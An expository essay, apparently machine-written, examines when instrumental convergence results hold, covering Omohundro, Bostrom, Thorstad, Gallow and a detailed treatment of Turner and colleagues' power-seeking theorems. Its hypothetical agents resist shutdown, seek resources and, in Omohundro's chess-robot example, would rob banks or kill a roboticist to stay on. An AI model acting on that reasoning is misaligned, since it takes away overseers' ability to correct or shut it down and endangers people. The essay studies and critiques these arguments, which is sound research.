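# When do instrumental convergence results apply to real-world decision environments?

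## What is instrumental convergence, and what would it predict?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to write a novel both have a use for money. The means usually proposed are survival, resources and, above all, power, which Tarsney (2025) describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* as the ability to influence outcomes in the world. The claim matters in AI safety because it seems to allow predictions about a machine whose final goals nobody knows.

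The stock example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it has no fear of death. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the example at a conference in March 2008. The transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, covers any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal design.

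*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls such means "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They include improving oneself, protecting oneself, protecting one's goals from change, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) restates each drive as a conditional. For example, if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and more resources help it play better, then it should try to get more resources. That more resources help is a claim about the environment, and it can be false. Omohundro also acknowledges "perverse" goals for which the drives fail, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but sets them aside as irrelevant to most real systems.

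The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he says some instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would make success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources.

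Bostrom qualifies the thesis substantially. His argument for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Agents without efficient technology for gathering resources may find it not worth the effort, and an agent that arrives later than equally powerful rivals may find no resources left. His strongest predictions concern a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious opposition. Even a tiny goal might lead such an agent to keep using resources. If its goal were to make 32 paperclips, it could make them and then spend further resources on checking the count repeatedly, for as long as no other action had higher expected utility.

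Goal preservation has exceptions too. Omohundro and Bostrom both allow that an agent might rewrite its own goals to make a promise or a threat credible. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

### From useful means to catastrophic pursuit

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad separates Bostrom's sentence into two claims. The first, *goal realization*, is that certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The second, *goal pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second claim from the first.

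Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, similarly distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might well help with Gallow's ends, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, since the attempt would take time worth more than the money and might fail. Similarly, if an artificial agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or developing advanced technology first would only delay the milk.

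Some people reply that such means would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small has already assumed something about its desires. That seems right for drawbacks such as harm to bystanders. It is less convincing for time and materials, which better technology can save for agents with very different desires. Bostrom gives the example of a self-reproducing space probe, where one successful launch would be enough to gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe. But this does not answer the milk case, because when speed is the whole goal, even a detour that uses few resources causes delay.

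An agent's other values can also keep it from pursuing something that would help with its goals. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. By contrast, the chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) has reason to rob banks because it could use the money for chess books and tutors. It even has reason to kill a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

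The two examples are consistent because Thorstad has several final goals, some of which a robbery would damage, while the robot has only one. Omohundro concludes that designers should put "prosocial terms" into the utility function. The disagreement is therefore about which of the two agents future AI systems will resemble, and we can't settle that from the meaning of "instrumental".

The goal pursuit claim doesn't specify how far agents will go. Thorstad therefore adds a third claim, *catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get more money, and very few seek total control over humanity, partly because they would fail but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

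Each claim therefore needs support beyond the claim before it. The step from realization to pursuit depends on the means' downsides and on what else the agent values. The step from pursuit to catastrophe requires a reason to think that the agent would not stop early and that its other goals would not outweigh the gain. Bostrom's paperclip checker is meant to provide such a reason. The example works only if further checking has no downside that matters to the agent, but there is such a downside for an agent that cares even moderately about the people in its way.

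### The basic tools

To test these claims one has to write down an agent's situation precisely, and researchers do it in two main ways.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, describes an environment by its *states*, the *actions* open to the agent, and the probabilities with which actions lead to new states. A *reward function* R gives each state a number. A *policy* is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The *discount rate* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward with every step of delay, so an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on collects

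R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

An optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible.

The chess robot from before earns 1 for every step on which it plays and 0 in a *terminal state*, a state it cannot leave, which represents permanent shutdown. Someone is about to press the switch. If the robot allows this, its future reward is 0. If it blocks the switch and plays forever, its future reward is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). If blocking reduces its reward now by c, then blocking is better than allowing shutdown exactly when c is smaller than γ/(1 − γ). The robot will give up as much as 9 units of reward to stay on at γ = 0.9, but only 1 at γ = 0.5. When c is 5, the far-sighted robot (γ = 0.9) blocks the switch and the short-sighted one (γ = 0.5) does not, although both earn the same reward for playing. This illustrates Bostrom's proviso about goals that extend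 into the future.

Tarsney uses the other description, which comes from decision theory. A *decision tree* has points where the agent chooses, points where chance determines what happens, and final outcomes at the ends of the branches. A policy for the whole tree (Tarsney says "strategy") yields a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The agent's *option set* at a given point is the set of lotteries it can still obtain from there. Its final goal is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and the *expected utility* of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Because u applies to whole outcomes, the agent's goal need not be a discounted sum of rewards.

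Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities 1, 0.4 and 0. One action gives an even chance of A or C, for an expected utility of 0.5, and another gives B for certain, for an expected utility of 0.4. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the gamble. If we swap the utilities of A and B, the gamble's expected utility falls to 0.2 and the certain option's rises to 1, so the agent chooses B. Reassigning the same utilities to different outcomes is called a *permutation*, and much of the formal work on instrumental convergence consists of counting what agents choose under different permutations.

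Gallow proves a general version of the reversal. If two acts in a one-off decision differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Convergence in such a decision can therefore only be a matter of how many goals favour an act. A sequence of choices offers another possible basis for convergence, because one act may leave open every option that another does, plus others.

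Both descriptions usually assume that the agent maximises expected utility. Omohundro defends this with the expected utility theorem, by which an agent that does not behave like an expected-utility maximiser is open to exploitation. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources. *AI prediction case study 5*, which assesses Omohundro's argument as a forecast, objects that this does not show that an AI will become a maximiser. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation for any real agent, so real agents get only part of the benefit. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having some incoherent beliefs. Tarsney is sceptical of the exploitation arguments but keeps the assumption as a standard account of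 instrumental rationality that leaves open what the agent's goals are.

There is a further gap with trained systems, because developers use reward as a training signal and the resulting network need not have that reward as its goal. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards goals if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They left open how far the networks of the time did this.

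### A tendency, a forecast and a risk

"Agents tend to seek power" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument over instrumental convergence arises because people switch between these meanings.

Instrumental convergence can describe a tendency across possible goals. To measure it, one draws goals at random from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, then finds the share for which a given action is best. The best-known formal results, the theorems of Turner and colleagues, are about this tendency, and so are Tarsney's. Gallow is willing to call an act convergent if an agent with random desires has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* acts. With ten acts, a 15 percent chance would qualify, though the agent would most likely choose something else. Even by this low standard, Gallow finds only three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving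 one's desires, and towards having more choices later. Survival and resources as such are not among them.

Instrumental convergence can also be a forecast about one agent. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values makes robbery the better choice, so half of the possible assignments favour robbery, but it would be unreasonable to conclude that Thorstad is as likely to rob her as to help her. Thorstad did not get his values by shuffling, and an AI system does not get its goals that way either. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we cannot use theorems that assume almost nothing about designers to predict what the designers' actual choices will produce.

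Tarsney draws a more modest conclusion from the tendency. If most possible goals favour some behaviour, and it is hard to confirm before deployment that training has removed it, then nobody should be *extremely* confident that a new agent lacks it. This seems right, but it only limits confidence and doesn't give a probability. It also depends on alignment being a hard problem, which Tarsney leaves undecided.

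Finally, it can be part of an estimate of risk, which needs much more. Thorstad takes the standard list of premises from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. By 2070:

1. it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic AI systems;
2. there are strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
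5. the problem grows until humanity has lost all power;
6. that loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the risk is the product of six probabilities. If each were 80 percent, to take an illustrative figure, the risk would be about 26 percent. Halving the fourth probability would lower the risk to 13 percent. Instrumental convergence bears mainly on the third and fourth premises, and a theorem about random goals bears on those two only when combined with a forecast about the systems people build.

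The theorems give conditions under which a tendency follows, but an agent can have reason to seek power without those conditions, so it is not necessarily safe where a theorem fails to apply. The far-sighted chess robot, for example, blocks its switch because of its own goal and circumstances, whatever most other goals would favour. The tendency is still useful when nobody knows an agent's goals, because it may be most of the available evidence about what the agent will do. The question is which features of a decision make a tendency across possible goals a good guide to what one particular agent will do.

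## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and under which conditions?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems about instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right leaves it with the same options as going left, under different labels, and possibly more. Take any assignment of rewards to states, and shuffle those rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the resulting assignments favour going right as favour going left. The theorems' conditions come from making "option", "different labels" and "favour" precise.

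Turner and colleagues' running example has eight states and no randomness. Six of the states can be pictured as two rooms, one to the left of the start and one to the right. From the start, the agent can enter either room or shut down. The left room has an entrance, L₀, and two spots, L₁ and L₂. The agent can stay at L₁ indefinitely, but from L₂ it has to move straight back to L₁. The right room has an entrance, R₀, and two spots, R₁ and R₂, and the agent can stay at either. Shutdown, written ∅, is a terminal state. No path leads from one room to the other or back to the start. The right room is therefore the left room plus the option of staying at R₂.

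### Options as lists of visits

To compare the rooms, we need a description of what the agent can do in each that leaves out its goal. Start a policy at some state, follow it forever, and keep a list with one entry per state. Each visit adds to that state's entry, and a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ of a visit. If e(x) is the list with 1 in the entry for state x and 0 everywhere else, the policy's *visit distribution* is

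f = e(s₀) + γ·E[e(s₁)] + γ²·E[e(s₂)] + …

where E averages over any randomness in the environment. At γ = 0.5, an agent that stays at L₁ makes 2 discounted visits there. An agent that starts at L₁ and alternates with L₂ makes 4/3 visits to L₁ and 2/3 of a visit to L₂. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so changing the policy only moves visits from some states to others.

The value of a policy is f·r, the sum of each entry in its list f multiplied by that state's reward. The environment fixes a finite set of lists, F(s), for each state s, and the reward function determines only which list in the set has the highest value. F(∅) has one member and F(L₁) has two. F(R₁) has three, because the agent can stay at R₁, alternate between R₁ and R₂, or move to R₂ and stay there.

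Some lists are not strictly best for any reward function at any discount rate. For example, alternating between R₁ and R₂ can't be strictly better than staying at whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such lists *dominated* and write F_nd(s) for the non-dominated lists. Alternating in the left room is not dominated, because it is the only way to keep collecting the reward at L₂.

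### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest value an agent with reward function R can get from state s. Averaging it over reward functions drawn from a distribution D nearly gives the measure they want, but it has two defects. It includes the reward for being at s now, which the agent can't change, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. They correct for both:

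POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E averages over reward functions drawn from D, whose rewards must be bounded. In the two-room example, let every state's reward be an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1:

- At ∅ the agent has no choice, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2.
- At R₁ it can spend every later step at the better of two spots. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.
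- At L₁, POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

In the formula for L₁, the agent can have the better of L₁ and L₂ on the next step, worth 2/3 on average. On the step after, it is at L₁ whichever it chose, which is worth 1/2, and then the pattern repeats. A very short-sighted agent cares only about the next step, so its POWER at L₁ is close to the 2/3 it would have at R₁. As γ approaches 1, POWER at L₁ falls to 7/12. For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, shutdown has the least POWER of the three states and R₁ the most.

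If the value of each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of n options averages n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to an older measure called *empowerment*, which in simple environments is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in k steps. Empowerment requires choosing k, and in one of their examples its value depends on whether k is odd or even.

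An action *seeks more POWER* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. This definition compares two actions at one moment. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the paper's informal companion, gives the example of a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money seeks POWER and burning it gives POWER up, so we don't need to decide whether the clown was power-seeking overall.

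POWER measures what an agent could achieve. To describe what agents would do, Turner and colleagues use *optimality probability*, the chance that a reward function drawn from D has an optimal policy that takes action a at state s:

P(s, a, γ) = probability, over R drawn from D, that a is optimal at s

Both measures depend on D. If D always gives reward 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, then ∅ has the most POWER and shutting down is optimal with probability 1. A claim about what agents "tend" to do therefore needs more than a choice of D.

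### "Most" as a vote

Turner and colleagues start from any D at all, including one that contains a single reward function, and form every version of it that results from permuting which states get which rewards. They call this collection the *orbit* of D. An inequality between two quantities A and B holds for "most" distributions, written A ≥most B, when for every D

(number of orbit members with A > B) ≥ (number of orbit members with A < B).

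They compare this to an election in which each orbit member has one vote and abstains if there is a tie. An evenly split vote still counts as "most" under the definition. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state of the two-room example and 0 to the rest has eight permutations. Three make going left optimal, three make going right optimal, and two put the reward at the start or at shutdown, which does not separate left from right. If two states get a reward of 1 instead, there are 28 permutations. At γ = 0.9, ten favour right and eight favour left, because the right room has an extra possibility. The other ten either make left and right equally good or make shutdown best.

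When every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint reward distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has one member, and "≥most" becomes an ordinary inequality between two averages or two probabilities.

The last definition compares sets of options. A set X *contains a copy* of X′ if X′ can be turned into a subset of X by relabelling states, using only swaps between pairs of states and leaving the rest alone. In the example, going left allows four visit distributions and going right allows six. Swapping L₀ with R₀, L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂ turns the four left distributions into four of the right ones, so the right set contains a copy of the left set.

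### Why left cannot win

Suppose some reward function R makes going left strictly better than going right. Let R* be the same reward function after the swap, and write left(R) for the best value the agent can get by going left under R. Then

left(R*) ≤ right(R) < left(R) ≤ right(R*).

The middle inequality is the assumption. The last holds because, under R*, the agent can do in the right room whatever it did in the left room under R, and collect the same rewards. The first holds because, under R*, the left room has the rewards that part of the right room had under R, so it can't be worth more than the whole right room was under R. This step requires that applying the swap twice restores the original arrangement, which is why the definition allows only swaps of pairs.

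If a reward function R favors going left, its swapped version R* favors going right. For example, if R gives 1 to L₁ and L₂, then R* gives 1 to R₁ and R₂. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left. The proof for POWER is the same but uses averages over D instead of single values.

An action can be better than its rival and still not be optimal. If shutdown is better than entering either room, for example, neither room is optimal. The swap must therefore leave the value of every other action unchanged. It does so in the example because an agent that shuts down never visits either room. In general, Turner and colleagues ensure this by requiring that the states beyond the two actions can be reached only through those actions.

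### Results for every discount rate

Proposition 6.6 concerns states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1

POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).

Proposition 6.9 concerns two actions, a and a′, at the same state s. Let F_a be the visit distributions open to an agent that takes a at s, and suppose that F_a contains a copy of F_a′. Then, again for every γ:

- the expected POWER after a is ≥most the expected POWER after a′, provided the agent can't return to s after taking a′;
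- P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), provided the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent action, at s.

Both propositions also show that the reverse "≥most" statement is false when γ is strictly between 0 and 1 and the larger set contains a non-dominated option outside the copy. Staying at R₂ is such an option, so for some reward distributions, more permutations favor going right than favor the alternative, and there is no distribution for which fewer do.

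The comparisons hold pair by pair. For most permutations ∅ has no more POWER than L₁, and for most permutations L₁ has no more than R₁, but these may be different permutations, so it does not follow that most permutations put all three in that order.

Turner and colleagues warn that the symmetries these propositions require are hard to satisfy. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of a small game in which an agent can take candy now and keep it forever, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Waiting allows two final outcomes, while taking candy allows only one. But no relabelling turns "candy from the next step on" into "one step of waiting, then chocolate from then on", so the one-step delay puts the game outside Proposition 6.9.

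The proposition's condition is sufficient for the tendency but not necessary. This game does not meet the condition, yet with independent uniform rewards, waiting is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from about 1/2 for a very short-sighted agent (γ near 0) to about 2/3 for a very far-sighted one (γ near 1).

### Results for the long run

The remaining results avoid the problem of delay by ignoring everything that happens only once. In the limit as γ approaches 1, an optimal agent maximizes its average reward per step, and rewards it collects on the way stop mattering. Turner and colleagues multiply each visit distribution by (1 − γ) and take this limit, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. They call this a *recurrent state distribution*, referred to here as a "long-run pattern". Six are possible from the start state of the two-room example: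 the agent can stay at L₁, R₁, R₂ or ∅, or alternate within either room, though alternating on the right is dominated.

Proposition 6.12 uses these patterns to compare the POWER of two states, s and s′, at γ = 1. If the patterns available from s contain a copy of the non-dominated patterns available from s′, then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1).

Theorem 6.13, the main result, concerns where optimal agents end up. Let X and X′ be two sets of long-run patterns available from s. Suppose X contains a copy of X′, and the patterns in X and X′ share no states with any other non-dominated pattern. Then

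P(X, average) ≥most P(X′, average),

where P(X, average) is the chance that some pattern in X gives the highest average reward. As before, the reverse fails if X has a further non-dominated pattern outside the copy.

If every pattern consists of staying in one state, we can find a copy by counting those states. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* applies this to a position in noughts and crosses, where the game stays forever on its final board. Five of the available moves end the game immediately, while the sixth allows the game to reach any of five other final boards. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, a far-sighted agent has a 50 percent chance of preferring the move that prolongs the game and a 10 percent chance of preferring each of the other moves.

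Corollary 6.14 needs even less. Suppose the agent can reach, and then stay in, at least two different states. For any one such state x,

P(every pattern except staying at x, average) ≥most P(staying at x, average),

and if there is a third such state the reverse fails. No search for symmetry is necessary, because we can always swap one state with another. Shutdown is usually a state of this kind, so the corollary yields the result for which the paper is best known, that agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid being shut down.

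In the two-room example with uniform rewards, a direct calculation gives a probability of about 47 percent that going right is best in the long run, compared with 29 percent for going left and 24 percent for shutdown. Going right is therefore the most likely to be best, but falls short of a majority. Shutdown becomes less likely to be best as the number of alternatives grows. If there are n states in which the agent can stay for good, and their rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, shutdown is best with probability at most 1/n.

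The theorems above give no such percentages for orbits in general. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) later proved lower bounds on the strength of the tendency. According to these bounds, a larger share of goals favours power-seeking as more power is at stake.

### Pac-Man

Turner and colleagues apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the maze, the ghosts and the moves but drop the score, so any assignment of rewards to game states counts as a possible goal. When a ghost kills the player, the game stays forever on a "game over" screen that shows the final configuration. In the position they consider, going left kills the player immediately, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run patterns.

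Corollary 6.14 implies that, for most permutations of any reward function, the best long-run pattern is something other than staying on that screen. The screen is terminal, so an agent that goes left can reach none of the other patterns. An agent that maximises average reward therefore tends not to go left, whether or not its rewards resemble the original score.

This conclusion applies only to the death on the left. Because each screen shows how the game ended, dying ten moves later leads to a different terminal state, which is one of the alternatives that outnumber dying now. An agent that most prefers one of those later screens will avoid the ghost now in order to die later. In the version of the example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, every death leads to the same screen, so the corollary applies to death in general. How a modeller represents shutdown therefore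 affects what the theorem predicts, which is one case of a wider problem about how to count outcomes.

By the corollary, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to idle forever on one exact spot in the centre of a room, but it may well cross that spot. Avoiding a permanent stay in a state means avoiding the state altogether only if the state is terminal, because the agent can leave any other state.

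### The conditions

| Condition | Results that need it | Its role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent always knows its current state | All | It makes the agent's options a finite set of visit distributions |
| The agent follows an optimal policy | All | It lets us infer behaviour from value |
| Rewards belong to states | All | Relabelling the states then moves the rewards with them |
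| The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller, by swapping pairs | All; automatic in Corollary 6.14 | It gives every opposing vote a partner |
| The agent can't return to the choice after taking the action with fewer options | Proposition 6.9, for POWER | It makes the options after the action independent of what the agent would choose on a second visit |
| The agent reaches the states beyond the fork only through the two actions under comparison | Proposition 6.9, for optimality | It keeps the value of other actions fixed under the swap |
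| The patterns under comparison share no states with other non-dominated patterns | Theorem 6.13; automatic in Corollary 6.14 | It keeps the value of the other patterns fixed under the swap |
| The agent maximises average reward (γ = 1) | Proposition 6.12, Theorem 6.13, Corollary 6.14 | It removes rewards the agent collects only on the way |

The theorems require full information, as in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything that matters. The next state must also depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that irregular randomness can destroy the copies that Theorem 6.13 needs.

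Under the condition on rewards, L₁ in the two-room example earns the same reward on every visit, so no reward function can express the goal "visit L₁ exactly once". A modeller can add a memory of past visits to the state, but this creates new states, which changes what there is to count.

Optimality is a demanding assumption. By the definition of POWER, you are able to win next week's lottery because some policy buys the winning ticket, even if you have no way of finding that policy. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between two sides. One has two terminal states that are easy to find. The other has one that is easy to find and two that are each reached by a single action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an optimal agent has more POWER in the long run on the side with three states, 3/4 against 2/3. An agent that hasn't found the hidden actions does better on the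 side with two, where it can expect 2/3 instead of 1/2. Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent can actually find, but the propositions above rank states and actions only for optimal agents.

The average-reward results on POWER extend beyond γ = 1 because POWER changes continuously with γ. If an action seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1, it also does so at discount rates close enough to 1, though how close depends on the environment. Turner and colleagues left extending the long-run optimality results in the same way to future work.

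The definition of "most" counts each permutation of the rewards equally, which is all the proofs need. A forecast must also account for how likely people are to build an agent with each permutation, since those likelihoods can differ. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad's objection about the old lady is the same point. A note added in May 2023 to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* reaffirms the post's narrow technical claims but calls the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because of its unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

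### More POWER, chosen less often

Optimal agents need not seek POWER. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample, and *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), a post under Turner's forum name, adds a story suggested by Rohin Shah, one of the paper's coauthors. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. After trade school you can still go to college, so trade school leaves three careers open, compared with two after college.

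Suppose only the careers carry rewards, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For a far-sighted agent, POWER is 3/4 at trade school and 2/3 at college. But trade school is the best first step only for someone whose best career is the third one. Everyone else would reach their best career later by going to trade school first, so they go straight to college. The optimality probability is therefore 1/3 for trade school and 2/3 for college, which means college is more likely to be optimal even though it has less POWER.

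The two measures can disagree because POWER averages how well agents can do, while optimality probability measures how often one action beats another, however small the margin. Two people in three want a career that trade school leads to later than college does, and even a slight delay makes college the better choice for them. The example does not contradict Theorem 6.13, which is about where agents end up. Both actions can lead to the college careers, so we can't infer an agent's first action from where it ends up. Where an agent tends to go depends on where it starts. TurnTrout had hoped to prove that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power, but concluded that the example rules this out.

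Skewed rewards can have the same effect. In another environment from *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, one action leads to a state with no further choice and another to a state that leaves a choice open. If rewards are independent but bunched towards the top of their range, the action that ends further choice is optimal about 91 percent of the time at one discount rate. This happens because the return from a path through several states is a weighted average of several reward draws, which is extreme less often than a single draw.

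We can therefore use the long-run results to predict an agent's next action only at a state where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. The action leading to the larger set tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal for average reward. Turner and colleagues think such states are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

The step from staying alive to taking resources, which matters most for AI risk, also lacks a fork. The paper only conjectures that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Turner supports the conjecture by informally comparing the terminal states an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months to those it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. The agent should be able to reach many more with the larger budget, and by the same reasoning it could reach the most with nearly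 all the world's resources.

A million dollars plausibly gives an agent more outcomes to choose from than a smaller budget does, but that alone doesn't determine whether the agent will seek the money. If the larger budget can also buy everything the smaller one can, then having it is at least as good for every goal, but getting it may not be worth the trouble. An agent whose favourite outcome costs $1,000 has no reason to get rich first, just as someone who wants a career that requires college has no reason to go to trade school. The argument works for agents whose best outcomes are out of reach without the money. Estimating how many agents that includes requires comparing the number of outcomes that need the money with the number that don't, and accounting for the effort of getting it.

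## Do the conditions hold when the world is random, reversible or partly hidden?

In the two-room example, every move succeeds, some moves cannot be undone, the agent lives forever unless it shuts down, and it always knows where it is. Few real settings are like this. The first difficulty is chance. Turner and colleagues write that their theorems "apply to stochastic environments", where chance affects what an action leads to. They acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the required copies hard to find, and critics of the paper argue that the theorems generally do not apply in such environments.

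### Randomness

The definitions allow for chance, because a visit distribution averages over random outcomes. But relabelling changes the names of states, not the probabilities, so one lottery is a copy of another only if their probabilities match exactly. Suppose the left door leads to A with probability 0.8 and otherwise to X. Behind the right door, the agent can aim for B or C, and it succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets Y. Swapping A with B and X with Y turns the left lottery into one of the right ones, so the right side contains a copy of the left. If the left door led to A with probability 0.79 instead, the right side would not contain a copy.

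*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) restates the condition for lotteries over any kind of outcome, but still requires this exact match. It says the analysis of one example "would proceed similarly" if the example involved chance, which is right only if matching lotteries exist.

The mismatch between 0.8 and 0.79 hardly matters to the agent. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, it changes the value of going left by at most 0.01, so it can change the best choice only for goals that value left and right within 0.01 of each other. If the utilities are also independent and uniform, this is at most 2.5 percent of goals. A theorem about approximate copies would cover such cases, and Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of options as future work.

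Shutdown causes a larger mismatch. Suppose an agent that accepts shutdown gets the outcome "off" for certain. If it tries to stay on, it picks one of three other outcomes and gets it with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2 the attempt fails and it ends up off anyway. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the options from staying on do not contain a copy of accepting shutdown. But if m is the utility of the best of the three outcomes, staying on is better when

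0.8m + 0.2u(off) > u(off), which is true exactly when m > u(off).

With independent uniform utilities, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best for 3/4 of goals. The risk of failure doesn't reduce this share, because an agent that fails is no worse off than one that accepted. The result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, since 18 of the 24 permutations of any four different utilities favour staying on. Most goals therefore favour staying on, in the theorems' sense of "most", even though the theorems' condition fails. As in the candy game, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

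In this case we can repair the argument by hand. Both choices carry at least a 20 percent chance of "off", and removing that shared part leaves a free choice among three outcomes on one side and certain shutdown on the other. The repair stops working if failure leads to a separate fifth outcome, such as being switched on but damaged. A uniform draw for u(off) falls below any value v between 0 and 1 with probability v, so the share of goals that favour staying on equals its average value:

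0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

The tendency to stay on is now slightly weaker, and with a little more variety in the outcomes it is no longer guaranteed. Suppose there are two kinds of damage, each with probability 0.1. With uniform utilities, the share of goals that favour staying on is still 0.70. But suppose an agent wants only to avoid one of the six outcomes and is indifferent among the rest. If it wants to avoid being off, it stays on. If it wants to avoid either kind of damage, it accepts shutdown, which is safe. If it wants to avoid one of the three outcomes it could aim for, it can aim for another, so it is indifferent between staying on and shutdown. Two permutations of this goal favour shutdown and only one favours staying on, so no theorem could show that most permutations with a preference favour staying on for every distribution here.

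Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts has the same problem. Going left still always leads to one particular "game over" screen. But every screen shows where the ghosts are, so an agent that survives can't be sure of ending on any particular screen later. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two states that the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in, and now the only one is the "game over" screen from immediate death. How many goals still favour survival depends on how much control the agent keeps. If luck alone determined the later screens, and there were very many of them, surviving would be worth about 1/2 under uniform rewards, and only about half of goals would favour it.

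Randomness matters less when the agent can try again. If a door sticks one time in five, an agent that keeps pushing will eventually get through, and the delay doesn't affect its long-run average reward. The long-run patterns available beyond the door are the same as if it always opened. Randomness alone therefore doesn't put an environment outside the theorems, but the critics are right about environments where one unlucky draw has permanent and irregular consequences, as it does in most attempts to resist shutdown.

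### Actions the agent can undo

Being able to try again helps with randomness, but it makes the agent's next action harder to predict. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much POWER a reversible step can gain. If rewards lie between b and c, and each of two states can reach the other in one step for certain, then

|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, the difference in POWER is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. An agent in the worse state can move to the better one, and losing one step matters little when many future steps count. Even if two states are ten such steps apart, their POWER differs by at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99. By contrast, the gap between shutdown and R₁ in the two-room example is 1/6 at every discount rate, because the agent cannot leave shutdown.

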